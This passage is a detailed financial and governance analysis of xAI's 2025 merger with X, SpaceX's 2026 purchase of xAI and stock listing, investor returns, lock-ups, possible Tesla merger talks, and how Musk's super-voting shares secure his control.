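Musk published the values of the two companies but not the ratio at which X shares were exchanged for xAI shares. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). Ortutay (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* that both companies were private and did not have to disclose their finances. That summer, Davis (2025) still did not know how many shares X's owners had received, according to *All in the Family*, a study of the merger for the valuation firm Mercer Capital.

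Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, so X's owners were due about 29 percent of the new company. xAI's last completed share sale, Series C, had valued it at about $51 billion. At that valuation, with X still at $33 billion, X's owners would have been due 39 percent. The higher valuation therefore left xAI's existing shareholders with a larger share of the new company.

Neither price had much support from independent buyers. X's $33 billion price was the $32 billion valuation from the March sale plus the money that sale raised, and Musk had taken part in it. For xAI, reports in February described a $10 billion round at a $75 billion valuation. Bensinger, in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*, cited a report that the round had already closed, but it probably hadn't, because SpaceX's accounts list no preferred shares sold between Series C and Series D.

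X's owners received common stock, which gave xAI's earlier investors some protection. If the combined company had failed, holders of Series A, B and C shares would have had a claim to $13.8 billion before X's former owners got anything. But X's lenders still had first claim on X's assets.

### The xAI shares that X already owned

In 2023, Musk promised X's investors 25 percent of xAI. The shares went to X itself, which gave xAI access to its data in return, according to Davis. The investors could benefit only through their X shares, and X's lenders had a prior claim on the company's assets.

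Davis estimates that later funding rounds reduced the stake to around 12 percent. However, xAI had about 1.5 billion shares before Series B and sold another 862 million in Series B and C, which suggests that X's 250 million shares were a little under 11 percent of the total.

X's $33 billion price therefore included some of xAI. People who bought X shares in March 2025 were buying a claim on everything X owned, and the merger took its value for X from that sale. How much of the price was really xAI depends on how one values the stake:

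| Way of valuing X's xAI shares | Value of the stake, $ billion | Left for the social network, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Series C price of $21.65 a share | 5.4 | 27.6 |
| Same number of shares, with all of xAI worth $80 billion | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Davis's estimate, 12 percent of $80 billion | 9.6 | 23.4 |

By the lowest estimate, X's stake in xAI made up a sixth of X's price. The highest estimate leaves a value of $23.4 billion after debt for the social network itself, about six times what Fidelity's estimates had implied five months earlier.

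X's price reasonably included its stake in xAI, since X's owners were giving that stake up. But it is unclear whether the $80 billion for xAI also included the xAI shares that X held. If it did, adding it to X's $33 billion counts the stake twice. The combined company would then have been worth about $104.5 billion, and X's owners should have received 31.6 percent of it. If the $80 billion excluded those shares, the total was $113 billion and 29.2 percent was right.

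The difference is worth about $2.5 billion. The ratio of 2.776 isn't enough to determine which method Musk's advisers used, because SpaceX's accounts combine X's past share counts with its own and don't show how many X Holdings shares existed.

### Nobody bargained over the price

When one company buys another, each normally hires its own bank and lawyers. If the same person controls both, careful boards also set up committees of directors with no stake in the deal, and a bank may state in a letter, called a *fairness opinion*, that the price is fair from a financial point of view.

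Morgan Stanley advised both xAI and X on their merger. It had also advised Musk on buying Twitter and led the banks that lent him money for the purchase. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised xAI, X and Musk, according to the firm's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025). Mike Ringler, one of the two partners who led its team, was the lawyer named on Musk's Twitter filing in 2022, when he worked for another firm.

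Davis could not find out whether either board had an independent committee, and thought Morgan Stanley had probably not written a fairness opinion. Such a committee needs independent directors, and the last public list of xAI's directors, from late 2023, included only Musk.

One xAI shareholder told Bensinger that Musk did not ask investors for approval. Musk told them that the companies were already working closely together and that the deal would tie X more closely to Grok. The shareholder was not surprised and saw the merger as Musk bringing his companies under one management. Prince Alwaleed, a large minority investor, said he had requested the merger himself, though it is hard to tell whether his request made any difference. The commentator Siegler had predicted months earlier that Musk would use xAI to cover the losses of Twitter's backers.

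Musk had a personal interest in a high price for X. He had put up about three-quarters of X's equity but could have owned at most about 60 percent of xAI, even counting his part of X's stake in it, because outside investors had bought most or all of Series B and C, which were more than a third of xAI's shares. Each dollar the exchange moved from xAI's shareholders to X's would therefore have left him slightly richer.

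Musk's control of both companies also meant that no auditor had to decide whether X was worth $33 billion. A company that buys an unrelated business has to record what it bought at current values, which auditors examine. SpaceX accounted for this merger as a reorganisation of companies that Musk already controlled, so X's assets and debts kept their old book values.

### Why nobody is known to have sued

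In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a company's directors may have to prove that both the price and the process of a deal were fair if a controlling shareholder is on both sides and minority investors sue. They can usually avoid this test, known as *entire fairness*, if an independent committee negotiates the deal and a majority of the minority shareholders vote for it.

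Musk faced such a case after Tesla bought the solar panel company SolarCity in 2016. He owned about 22 percent of each company at the time, and shareholders sued. He won in 2022, but only after a court had examined the price and the process.

xAI and X were Nevada companies, and Nevada law is kinder to controlling shareholders. The D&O Diary (2026), in an article on the later SpaceX deal, explained that investors there must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, while unfair dealing alone is not enough. An xAI shareholder who thought X overpriced would have needed evidence that Musk or the directors knew they were doing wrong, and would have had to look for it without access to the companies' finances.

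By the summer of 2025, Davis had found no lawsuit by minority shareholders of either company, and none has come to light since. Davis suggested that they might all have signed agreements not to sue. Tesla shareholders have sued in Delaware over Musk's decisions to buy Twitter and to start xAI, but their suits don't challenge the price at which he merged the two companies.

Many of the investors also had little to gain from suing. Suppose X was really worth $23 billion and xAI $80 billion. X's owners would still have received 29 percent of the combined $103 billion, or about $30 billion, which is $7 billion more than they brought in. xAI's shareholders would have lost that $7 billion. But an investor with 1 percent of each company would have lost $70 million on its xAI shares and gained $70 million on its X shares. Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Vy Capital all owned shares in both.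 Their exact stakes are unknown, so some of them may have lost money overall, but less than if they had owned only xAI shares.

Nvidia, AMD, BlackRock, Lightspeed, MGX and Oman's state fund had more to lose if xAI overpaid for X. xAI had named them as Series C buyers, and none was on the 2022 list of Twitter partners. Unless they had since bought into X, they had no X shares to offset the loss. None is known to have objected, and Nvidia and MGX bought more shares in Series E.

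### Was it a good deal for xAI?

Musk said the merger would combine the companies' "data, models, compute, distribution and talent." xAI was already training its models on X posts, and X users could already use Grok for free, as Sherwood News noted. An xAI investor could fairly ask why the company should pay $33 billion in shares, and take on X's loans, for things it already had.

One reason for the merger was that xAI could previously use X's data only by agreement with a company that had different shareholders. The two companies had to set a price for the data, and a price that favored one company's investors was unfair to the other's. Musk was on both sides of these deals. After the merger, the price no longer mattered because both businesses had the same owner. xAI also no longer had to worry that X would change its terms, sell to someone else or fail under its debts. A rival without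 its own social network could not easily get a similar supply of fresh posts or put its chatbot in front of an audience the size of X's, which had more than 600 million active users according to Sullivan & Cromwell's announcement.

These are real advantages, but xAI paid a high price for them. Davis's split values X's business at $35.4 billion including its debt, or about 13 times the $2.7 billion of revenue that Peers gives for 2024. Musk had paid about 8 times revenue for Twitter in 2022. The price looks better when compared with profit, because X had cut its costs so deeply. X made about $1.2 billion in 2024 before interest, tax, depreciation and various other items. xAI paid roughly 30 times that, the same multiple Davis gives for the Twitter purchase, which he calls overpriced. X also paid more than $1 billion a year in interest on its loans, so it could contribute very little to xAI's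 spending on chips.

The $45 billion headline price was $1 billion more than Musk had paid for Twitter. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Bensinger that this was no coincidence. X's $33 billion of equity was also slightly more than the roughly $31 billion that Musk and his partners had put in. Investors who were down more than 70 percent as of the previous autumn recovered roughly their whole investment on paper through the merger.

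Techdirt's *The X/xAI Shell Game* described the deal as a way to move disappointed Twitter investors into the booming market for AI, and as probably an overpayment by xAI's investors for a "toxic asset." It also quoted Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who suspected that X's March share sale might have been designed to support the merger price. Levine wrote that you give money to a private Musk company "because you trust Musk to make decisions," so he thought none of this would matter to the shareholders.

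Later share prices don't show that xAI's investors lost money. In June 2025, employees sold shares at a price that valued the combined company at $113 billion, the same total Musk had announced. Series D buyers, including SpaceX, paid 69 percent more per share that year than Series C buyers had paid before the merger. But investors were paying more and more for AI companies in general, and xAI might have sold for even more without X and its debts.

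There is stronger evidence that the deal rescued X's backers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026), by May 2026, after the sale to SpaceX, X's former owners held a SpaceX stake worth roughly $100 billion, a return of nearly 200 percent. Most of that gain came after the X merger, but without the merger they would have owned only a small indirect part of xAI.

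The deal rewarded investors who had stayed with Musk through heavy losses, whether he meant to rescue them or to strengthen xAI. Ellison and Binance, neither of which appeared on xAI's published lists of investors, now owned shares in xAI without having put in new money. Investors with that experience have good reason to back Musk again and little reason to insist on contractual rights.

### What the merger changed for Grok

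Little changed for people using Grok on X on the day of the merger. The merger had a larger effect on who would bear the cost of any harm Grok did there.

Before the merger, X was in principle a separate customer of xAI. It could have asked for test results before offering a new version of Grok, or refused to carry a version that produced abusive posts. If Grok had driven away X's advertisers, X's minority investors could have asked why their company was losing money over xAI's mistake. Musk ran both companies, so X was never likely to reject Grok, but its investors could still cite interests separate from xAI's. After the merger, the developer and the distributor had the same shareholders, who would bear any loss regardless of which business was at fault.

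The merger also brought two sets of EU legal duties into one group of companies. As a very large platform under the European Union's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of its service, including before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, and must pay for independent audits. The EU's AI Act places separate duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. A single Grok reply posted publicly on X could raise questions under both laws. By February 2026 the combined company faced "mounting regulatory scrutiny" because Grok had spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

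The merger may have helped safety in one respect. A single company could now retrain Grok, delete posts from X and switch off the feature connecting them without negotiating with anyone. It also had a financial reason to do so, because advertising on X brought in most of the company's revenue and advertisers had left the network once before. An investor worried about Grok could make this financial argument to Musk.

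But the same arrangement let xAI release a new version of Grok to X's users without an outside company reviewing it first. Harmful replies could spread on X within minutes, and they could end up in the training data for later models unless xAI filtered them out. Investors who objected to how X handled this could no longer stay invested in xAI without also being invested in X.

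## The 2026 sale to SpaceX and the stock market listing

SpaceX bought xAI, including X, on 2 February 2026, ten months after the X merger. It paid in its own shares, so xAI's investors became part-owners of a rocket and satellite business as well as an AI company. SpaceX listed its shares in June, which gave xAI's investors a market price for their holdings.

### The terms of the exchange

Each xAI share was priced at $75.46, the same price Series E buyers had paid, and became 0.1433 SpaceX shares. That implies a price of about $526.59 per SpaceX share. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company.

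The $125 billion valuation that some accounts give for xAI is too low. At $75.46 a share, that amount would cover fewer than 1.7 billion shares, and xAI had about 2 billion preferred shares outstanding before counting any common stock. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) values the combined company at $1.3 trillion, which fits the higher figure for xAI.

Shareholders kept roughly the same kind of voting stock they had before. The low-vote shares (Series B, C, D and E) became Class A shares in SpaceX, and the high-vote Series A shares became Class B.

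Some holders could take cash instead of SpaceX stock. SpaceX offered $75.46 a share for common stock and Series A shares held by any "eligible service provider", a term that would normally cover employees and perhaps some consultants and directors. Outside investors in the later rounds, including Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority, had to take SpaceX stock, which they couldn't yet sell on an exchange.

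One xAI customer, which the prospectus doesn't name, did especially well from the sale to SpaceX. It held *warrants*, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case close to zero. It was earning them gradually as it paid xAI under a contract, but the sale gave it all of the shares at once, including those it had not yet earned.

SpaceX split each of its shares into five on 4 May 2026. Adjusted for the split, one old xAI share corresponded to 0.7165 SpaceX shares, and the February price of a SpaceX share was equivalent to $105.32.

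### Why SpaceX made xAI a subsidiary

The structure meant to shield SpaceX from xAI's debts also applied to legal claims against xAI. Courts normally hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's wrongs only if the parent took part in them or ignored the legal separation between the two companies. Someone who won a lawsuit against xAI over images made with Grok would therefore usually have to collect from xAI rather than SpaceX.

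The default on SpaceX's own credit facility and the guarantees on xAI's chip leases showed that the separation was incomplete from the start. SpaceX's shareholders also own xAI, so a large judgment against xAI would still reduce the value of their shares.

Paying in shares had tax advantages. US law generally lets investors who exchange their shares for the buyer's shares put off tax on their profit until they sell the new shares, if the deal meets certain conditions. A taxable Series B investor who received $75.46 a share in cash would have had an immediate taxable gain of $63.49 a share. SpaceX also had far less than $250 billion in cash, so it could hardly have bought xAI any other way.

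### Who approved the sale

A merger normally needs approval from both companies' boards and then from their shareholders. Musk sat on both boards and held most of the shareholder votes in each company, so outside shareholders could not have blocked the sale. It is unclear whether either board asked independent directors to negotiate the price.

Others involved in the sale also had interests on both sides. Gracias was a SpaceX director, and his firm owned xAI shares and leased chips to xAI. Morgan Stanley, which had advised both sides of the X merger, advised SpaceX on the purchase and later helped run its listing.

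As in the X merger, no auditor had to decide whether the price, here $250 billion, was right.

### The case against the deal for SpaceX's shareholders

SpaceX's existing shareholders had more reason to object than xAI's did. They had invested in rockets and Starlink, and they gave up a fifth of the combined company for a business with an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. PitchBook estimated that SpaceX without xAI had revenue of nearly $16 billion that year and earned $7.5 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. xAI and X had $3.2 billion of revenue, about a sixth of the combined total.

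If xAI was overvalued, SpaceX's shareholders lost a lot of money. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion and xAI only $125 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.125 trillion, and the 80 percent that belonged to SpaceX's old shareholders would be worth $900 billion, so they would have lost $100 billion to xAI's owners.

Ross Gerber, an investment manager who already owned SpaceX shares, found its valuation at listing alarming because investors had valued the company at $400 billion thirteen months earlier. Morningstar's analysts thought SpaceX was worth $780 billion including xAI, and warned that xAI's lack of a clear competitive advantage could destroy value. PitchBook left xAI out of its financial model until it better understood how the deal would affect SpaceX.

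An xAI investor could also have complained about the ratio, because SpaceX had set a high price on its own shares too. In the autumn of 2025, SpaceX gave executives stock options with an exercise price of $42.40, adjusted for the split. Companies usually set this price at what they think the stock is worth. By February, SpaceX was valuing its stock at $105.32, about two and a half times as much. If the deal had used the autumn price for SpaceX and left xAI at $75.46, each xAI share would have become 1.78 SpaceX shares rather than 0.7165.

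The AI business has since done better than its critics expected, but much of its growth came from renting out computing power, which supports the case for buying xAI's data centres more than for buying Grok.

### What each round of investors made

A fund that put $100 million into Series B got 8.35 million xAI shares. These became 5.99 million SpaceX shares after the split, worth $808 million at the listing price of $135. Each xAI share was therefore worth $96.73, whichever round it came from, so returns depended entirely on the price each investor paid.

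| Series | Price paid per xAI share | Value at listing as a multiple of the price paid | SpaceX share price needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | 96.7 | $1.40 |
| B | $11.97 | 8.1 | $16.71 |
| C | $21.65 | 4.5 | $30.22 |
| D | $36.56 | 2.6 | $51.03 |
| E | $75.46 | 1.3 | $105.32 |

Investors in Series B to E, excluding SpaceX, paid about $36.8 billion for shares worth $120 billion at the listing, or 3.3 times what they paid. More than half of their money went into Series E, which had the lowest return.

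Each share held by X's former owners became 2.776 xAI shares and then, after the split, 1.99 SpaceX shares, worth about $269 at the listing.

These are paper values, because early investors couldn't sell at $135. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares rose 19 percent on their first day and closed at $161. By late July they had fallen to about half of their June peak, which may have left Series E buyers with a loss for a while, since they break even at $105.32. In August SpaceX reported that spending on infrastructure and research had risen to $18 billion, from less than $3 billion a year earlier, and its finance chief expected similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters.

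The share price has since returned to roughly where it started. It fell more than 5 percent during trading on 4 December, according to 金融界's *美股异动* (2026). Percentages in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply that it closed that day at about $132. At that price, an old xAI share is worth $94.58, and Series E buyers have gained 25 percent.

### When investors can sell

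SpaceX offered 555,555,555 new shares to the public and had the option to sell up to 83,333,333 more, according to its *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026). It raised $86 billion from the listing by selling only about 5 percent of the company. The existing owners had promised the banks running the listing that they would not sell their shares for a set time. These agreements, called *lock-ups*, keep early investors from selling large numbers of shares at once.

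| Holder | Shares under lock-up, approximate | First permitted sales | End of lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 6.1 billion | June 2027 | 12 June 2027 |
| Several other shareholders, for part of their stock | 1.7 billion | Early 2027, after SpaceX's results for 2026 | Summer 2027, after second-quarter results |
| Everyone else | 4.7 billion | August 2026 | 8 December 2026 |

Investors in the bottom row could sell their shares in stages: 20 percent after SpaceX's August results, 35 percent in five steps between 20 August and 24 October, and 28 percent after the October results. SpaceX would have released another 10 percent early if the shares had traded at $175.50 or more for long enough before the August results, but the price had almost certainly fallen too far. They could therefore sell 83 percent by late October and must wait until the market closes on 8 December to sell the rest.

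*Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) describes these as the last restricted shares. But Musk and the shareholders with longer lock-ups hold more than 60 percent of the pre-listing shares, and most of their shares will stay restricted well into 2027.

The prospectus doesn't name the shareholders with longer lock-ups, so it is unclear how many of xAI's investors are among them. Kingdom Holding has a 180-day lock-up, so it can sell at least some of its stock this year.

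The lock-ups also barred holders from hedging against a fall in the share price or publicly announcing that they intended to sell. A fund that objected to how xAI released Grok could still criticise it, but couldn't openly threaten to sell its locked-up shares in protest.

Valor has another advantage when it wants to sell its shares. Along with Google and DFJ Growth, it is party to a 2020 agreement that gives certain SpaceX investors registration rights. Starting six months after the listing, those investors can together require the company to register their shares for a public sale of more than $250 million. The agreement was made three years before xAI was founded, so someone who invested only in xAI probably doesn't have this right.

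Many of SpaceX's new shareholders didn't choose the company, because funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index have to buy its stock. Nasdaq changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the index 15 trading days after listing, instead of the previous minimum of three months. These funds can't sell the stock over a disagreement about AI safety, but they can still vote their shares.

### What investors gained and gave up

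The biggest gain for xAI's investors was being able to sell their shares easily. Before the sale to SpaceX, they had to find a private buyer, and Musk's companies could make that difficult. Now a holder whose lock-up has ended can sell within seconds without asking anyone's permission.

They also get far more information. When xAI was private, its shareholders had only what they had negotiated or Musk chose to share. As a public company, SpaceX must publish quarterly accounts, have its annual accounts audited and disclose risks that matter to investors, and it can face legal action if these statements mislead investors.

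Those disclosures mainly cover finances. SpaceX would have to tell shareholders if Grok seriously threatened its business, but it doesn't have to publish safety test results that have no important effect on its finances. It also reports xAI and X together, so outsiders can't tell from the accounts how much Grok earns or how much the company spends on testing it. A listed company generally can't give important information privately to a favoured shareholder unless that shareholder agrees to keep it confidential, which would also restrict the shareholder's trading.

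In return, the investors gave up every right attached to their xAI stock. These included the right to be repaid before common shareholders, by then worth up to about $37.6 billion, and protection if xAI later sold shares at a low price. The repayment right mattered little because SpaceX valued xAI at more than six times that amount. For four months, the investors also ranked behind SpaceX's preferred shareholders, who were entitled to the first $6.5 billion if SpaceX was sold at a low price. This risk was small because SpaceX was worth more than $1 trillion, and it ended when the preferred shares converted to common stock at the listing.

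Losing xAI as a separate company mattered more. An investor with 1 percent of xAI ended up with about 0.2 percent of SpaceX. If a scandal over Grok then cost the company $10 billion, the investor's share of the loss would be about $20 million, compared with $100 million before the sale. xAI's original backers now have less money at stake in how Grok behaves. SpaceX shareholders from before the sale have more, though many of them had never chosen to invest in AI.

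The sale also made it harder for xAI's investors to sue. SpaceX is now xAI's only shareholder, and investors who lose their shares in a merger usually lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf. A claim that xAI overpaid for X, for example, most likely now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls. Investors may still be able to sue over harm done to them personally.

xAI also no longer has its own share price. Before the sale, a fund could refuse to buy into xAI's next round or offer less for the shares, and Musk would have seen the effect on the company's valuation. A fund that sells SpaceX stock now is also selling its stake in rockets and Starlink, so nobody can tell from the trade whether Grok was the reason.

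### The talks about merging with Tesla

SpaceX may also soon combine with Tesla. On 20 October 2026, Musk revealed that both companies had set up special committees of directors to consider a merger. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* that shareholders had requested the committees. The combined company would be worth about $3.5 trillion.

Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, so he has stayed out of their merger negotiations, which he called "an odd kabuki dance" (Gerut, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*, 2026). But SpaceX has said that a deal would need his approval, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). The directors can therefore negotiate without him, but they know he can reject any deal they reach.

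Tesla's other shareholders can also reject a merger with SpaceX, which outside shareholders could not do in either of xAI's mergers. Musk has about 85 percent of SpaceX's votes but only about 20 percent of Tesla's. He said a merger would need the support of a majority of all outstanding Tesla shares, which he called "quite a high hurdle" (Chittum, 2026, *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*). Shares that are not voted would in effect count against the deal.

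If Musk votes his fifth of Tesla in favour, the merger needs another 30 percent of all the shares, which is 37.5 percent of the shares he doesn't own. But many small shareholders never vote, and if only three-quarters of the outside shares take part, half of those would have to support the merger.

Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor at the University of Michigan, told Chittum that Tesla's shareholders might resist a merger with SpaceX at the market price but not one that paid them 20 to 40 percent more. SpaceX's shareholders, including xAI's former investors, would bear the cost of that premium. On 4 December, *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜* (胡, 2026) valued Tesla at $1.68 trillion and SpaceX at $1.88 trillion. At those values, a 30 percent premium paid in SpaceX shares would transfer about $230 billion from SpaceX's shareholders to Tesla's, before any benefit from combining the businesses.

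Musk would almost certainly control a merged Tesla and SpaceX. If SpaceX bought Tesla for between its market value and 30 percent more, and paid Tesla's shareholders in SpaceX shares with one vote each, he would have roughly 70 to 75 percent of the votes. The companies could agree on a different share structure. EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in November that they were discussing ownership and oversight.

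A vote by Tesla's shareholders on a merger would bind the company's board, unlike their 2025 vote on investing in xAI. But it might also be the last time they could outvote Musk, a power xAI's investors never had.

The two sides have not reached an agreement. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, who leads its committee, told shareholders on 3 December that the talks were making progress but might still fail. Shareholders re-elected her that day, although some firms that advise funds on how to vote had opposed her. *테슬라·스페이스X, 합병 목표시한 크리스마스* (박, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the companies were aiming for a deal by 25 December. It also mentions possible trouble with regulators because Tesla manufactures in China and SpaceX works for the US military. Bloomberg had reported in November that the timing could slip into early 2027.

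A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would again shrink the stake of xAI's original investors. The shares that SpaceX issued for xAI made up about 18 percent of SpaceX after the listing. If SpaceX bought Tesla with new shares at current market prices, that share would fall to between 9 and 10 percent.

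## How Musk's control works: votes, board seats, the charter and Texas law

Musk could decide both of xAI's mergers because many of his shares carried ten votes each. SpaceX has the same arrangement, which gives him about 83 percent of the votes with about 40 percent of the stock, not counting shares he hasn't earned yet. SpaceX's charter, its bylaws and Texas law also protect his position in ways that don't depend on the size of his majority.

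### Votes and directors at xAI

xAI's common stock came in two main classes. Class B was the high-vote kind, and holders of Series A preferred stock could convert their shares into it. Buyers in the later rounds could convert only into Class A, the low-vote kind.

SpaceX's accounts don't show how much of each class Musk owned, but the terms of the 2026 sale put an upper limit on his total stake. The sale valued xAI at $250 billion, or $75.46 a share, which implies about 3.3 billion shares. Buyers of Series B to E held 1.24 billion of these, or 37 percent, and Musk's partners in the Twitter purchase held roughly another 7 percent. If Musk bought none of the Series B to E shares himself, he owned less than about 55 percent of xAI, since employees and other Series A holders also had part of the remainder.

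Musk had a majority of the votes at xAI, and probably a very large one. He was its only listed director in 2023, and there is no record of an outsider joining the board before SpaceX bought the company.

Nevada law gave the other shareholders little help. According to The D&O Diary, it relies on presumptions in favour of directors and on safe harbours, which protect decisions that meet set conditions. A Nevada court would therefore be more likely to dismiss a suit against Musk early, before the shareholders who brought it could demand internal documents. The same article cites Matt Levine's point that somebody would probably have sued if two of Musk's companies had been public when they merged.

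### How a minority of shares becomes a majority of votes

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *p* of a company's shares. Each of the founder's shares has ten votes, and everyone else's have one. The founder's part of the total vote is

10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*)

The founder's share of the votes reaches one half when 10*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/11. A founder with more than about 9.1 percent of the shares therefore has a majority of the votes. One-sixth of the shares gives two-thirds of the votes, and 40 percent gives 87 percent.

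SpaceX doesn't fit the formula exactly, because Musk owns some one-vote Class A shares and other people own some ten-vote Class B shares. But other people's Class B holdings are shrinking. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk's percentage of the vote rises whenever another Class B holder sells. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities connected to them.

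Musk can also transfer Class B shares to family members, trusts and some charities without losing the extra votes. The shares have no expiry date, so his heirs could control SpaceX, and xAI with it, long after he stops running either.

### Counting the votes at SpaceX

The figure of 85 percent for Musk's votes describes SpaceX just before its listing, on 1 May 2026. It comes from these holdings:

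| Holder and type of share | Shares, million | Votes per share | Votes, million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Class A | 849 | 1 | 849 |
| Musk: Class B that he owns outright | 3,917 | 10 | 39,170 |
| Musk: Class B awards that he hasn't earned | 1,302 | 10 | 13,021 |
| Musk: options to buy Class B | 350 | 10 | 3,500 |
| Everyone else: Class A | 6,083 | 1 | 6,083 |
| Everyone else: Class B | 384 | 10 | 3,837 |
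| **Total** | **12,885** | | **66,460** |

Musk's four rows add up to 56,540 million votes, or 85.1 percent of the total. SpaceX counted his options because securities rules treat shares a person could buy within 60 days as already theirs. He can't vote those shares until he exercises the options, so the figure slightly overstates the votes he can cast today.

The listing barely lowered his share. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the second amendment to its prospectus, filed on 3 June, put his share at 84.4 percent after the sale of 555.6 million new Class A shares. SpaceX (2026) then announced that the banks had used their full option to buy another 83.3 million. The next table includes those shares.

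| Way of counting | Musk's part of the vote |
|---|---|
| Before the listing, with his options | 85.1% |
| Before the listing, with his options but without his unearned awards | 81.4% |
| After the listing, with his options | 84.3% |
| After the listing, without his options | 83.4% |
| After the listing, without his options or his unearned awards | 79.1% |

The fourth row is the best estimate of the share of votes Musk can cast. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), a Reuters report, gave a slightly lower figure of more than 82 percent since the listing, probably because it used an older share count. SpaceX's June filing also includes a count that seems to date from 31 March, which gives 82.3 percent. Other holders appear to have converted about 93 million Class B shares into Class A during April, and that alone raised Musk's share of the vote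 by about a percentage point.

The 48.4 percent in the headline includes his options and his unearned awards. Without them he owns about 40 percent of SpaceX.

Shares that SpaceX has issued since June are unlikely to have changed Musk's voting power much. Issuing another 500 million Class A shares to other people would reduce his share of the votes from 83.4 percent to about 82.7 percent. The charter authorises 36.1 billion Class A shares, of which about 7.6 billion existed after the listing. If SpaceX issued all the rest to other people, Musk would still have about 58 percent of the votes. Authorising more would require a shareholder vote, which he would decide.

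In theory, the board could also dilute Musk's voting power by creating up to 2.4 billion preferred shares and choosing how many votes each one carries, without asking shareholders. But Musk can remove the directors, so they are unlikely to use this power against him.

### The Mars and data centre awards

About a fifth of all the votes in SpaceX belong to shares that Musk has received but not earned. They come from two awards.

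In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk 1 billion Class B shares (adjusted for the later split) in fifteen equal parts. Each part has its own target for SpaceX's market value, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. At its early December share price of about $132, SpaceX was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, which is above the first three targets. But Musk earns none of the shares until there is also a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

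The other award began at xAI, which in November 2025 promised Musk shares worth 1 percent of the company each time its value passed one of twelve milestones, the first at $213 billion. It is unclear who at xAI approved this. The company passed the first milestone before SpaceX bought it, so Musk received 25.2 million Class A shares in SpaceX. They were worth about $2.65 billion at the price SpaceX had used for the purchase.

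In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled those shares and the rest of the xAI award, and replaced them with 302 million Class B shares. Musk earns these only if SpaceX's value rises far enough and the company completes data centres away from Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. If that figure refers to electrical power, it is about 100,000 times what SpaceX's AI equipment could draw in March.

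Musk exchanged shares he already had for a larger number that he may never earn. The new shares are Class B and he can vote them before meeting any target, so the exchange immediately replaced 25 million votes with 3 billion.

Musk would have 79 percent of the votes today even without the awards. The awards matter more for the future, because the unearned shares alone carry 13.0 billion votes, more than the 10.6 billion that all the other shareholders have together.

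Once Musk's lock-up ends in June 2027, he could exercise his options, sell all the other shares he owns outright and still have about 52 percent of the votes. He would then have earned less than 3 percent of the company's stock. This assumes that he stays at SpaceX, as both awards require, and that SpaceX doesn't issue many more shares in the meantime. He has given no sign of planning such a sale, but it would let him turn most of his investment into cash without giving up control of xAI.

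### Who elects the board

Holders of Class B shares, voting separately, elect 51 percent of SpaceX's directors, rounded up to a whole number. SpaceX had eight directors when it listed, so that meant five: Musk, Gracias, Nosek, Harrison and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. Class A and Class B holders vote together to elect the rest. Musk has most of the votes in both elections, so for now he chooses the whole board.

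The separate Class B election would matter if Musk lost his overall majority. It applies as long as any Class B share exists, so he could sell or give away nearly everything, keep only a few million Class B shares, and still choose most of the directors, provided nobody else had more Class B shares than he did. The one-in-eleven rule doesn't limit him here, because a majority of Class B is enough however small the class becomes.

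Roelof Botha, a long-time investor at the venture firm Sequoia, joined the board as its ninth director a few days after the listing. He is an independent director and a member of the audit committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Sequoia had invested in xAI's Series B and C rounds, so people from two of xAI's backers, Valor and Sequoia, now sit on the board of its parent company. Botha, a former finance chief of PayPal, has also known Musk for more than twenty years. The Class B holders had already filled their quota of five directors, which stays the same for a board of nine, so all shareholders probably elect Botha's seat together.

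SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because one person has more than half the votes for directors. It may therefore do without:

- a majority of independent directors
- a fully independent committee to choose candidates for the board
- a fully independent committee to set executives' pay
- yearly reviews of how those two committees perform.

SpaceX has used these exemptions less than it could. At the listing, the board judged five of its eight directors to be independent, and the addition of Botha makes it six of nine. But Nasdaq's definition of independence mostly concerns employment and business ties, so Nosek counts as independent although he worked with Musk at PayPal and has sat on SpaceX's board since 2008. All of these directors also need Musk's votes to keep their seats.

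The audit committee still has to be independent. It reviews deals above $120,000 between SpaceX and its insiders, and a member with an interest in a deal can't take part in the decision. SpaceX's policy approves some kinds of deal in advance, including executives' pay. The committee also helps the board oversee legal compliance, which would cover laws on AI. The prospectus doesn't describe a committee for AI model safety, though the board can create one at any time.

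### Removing Musk

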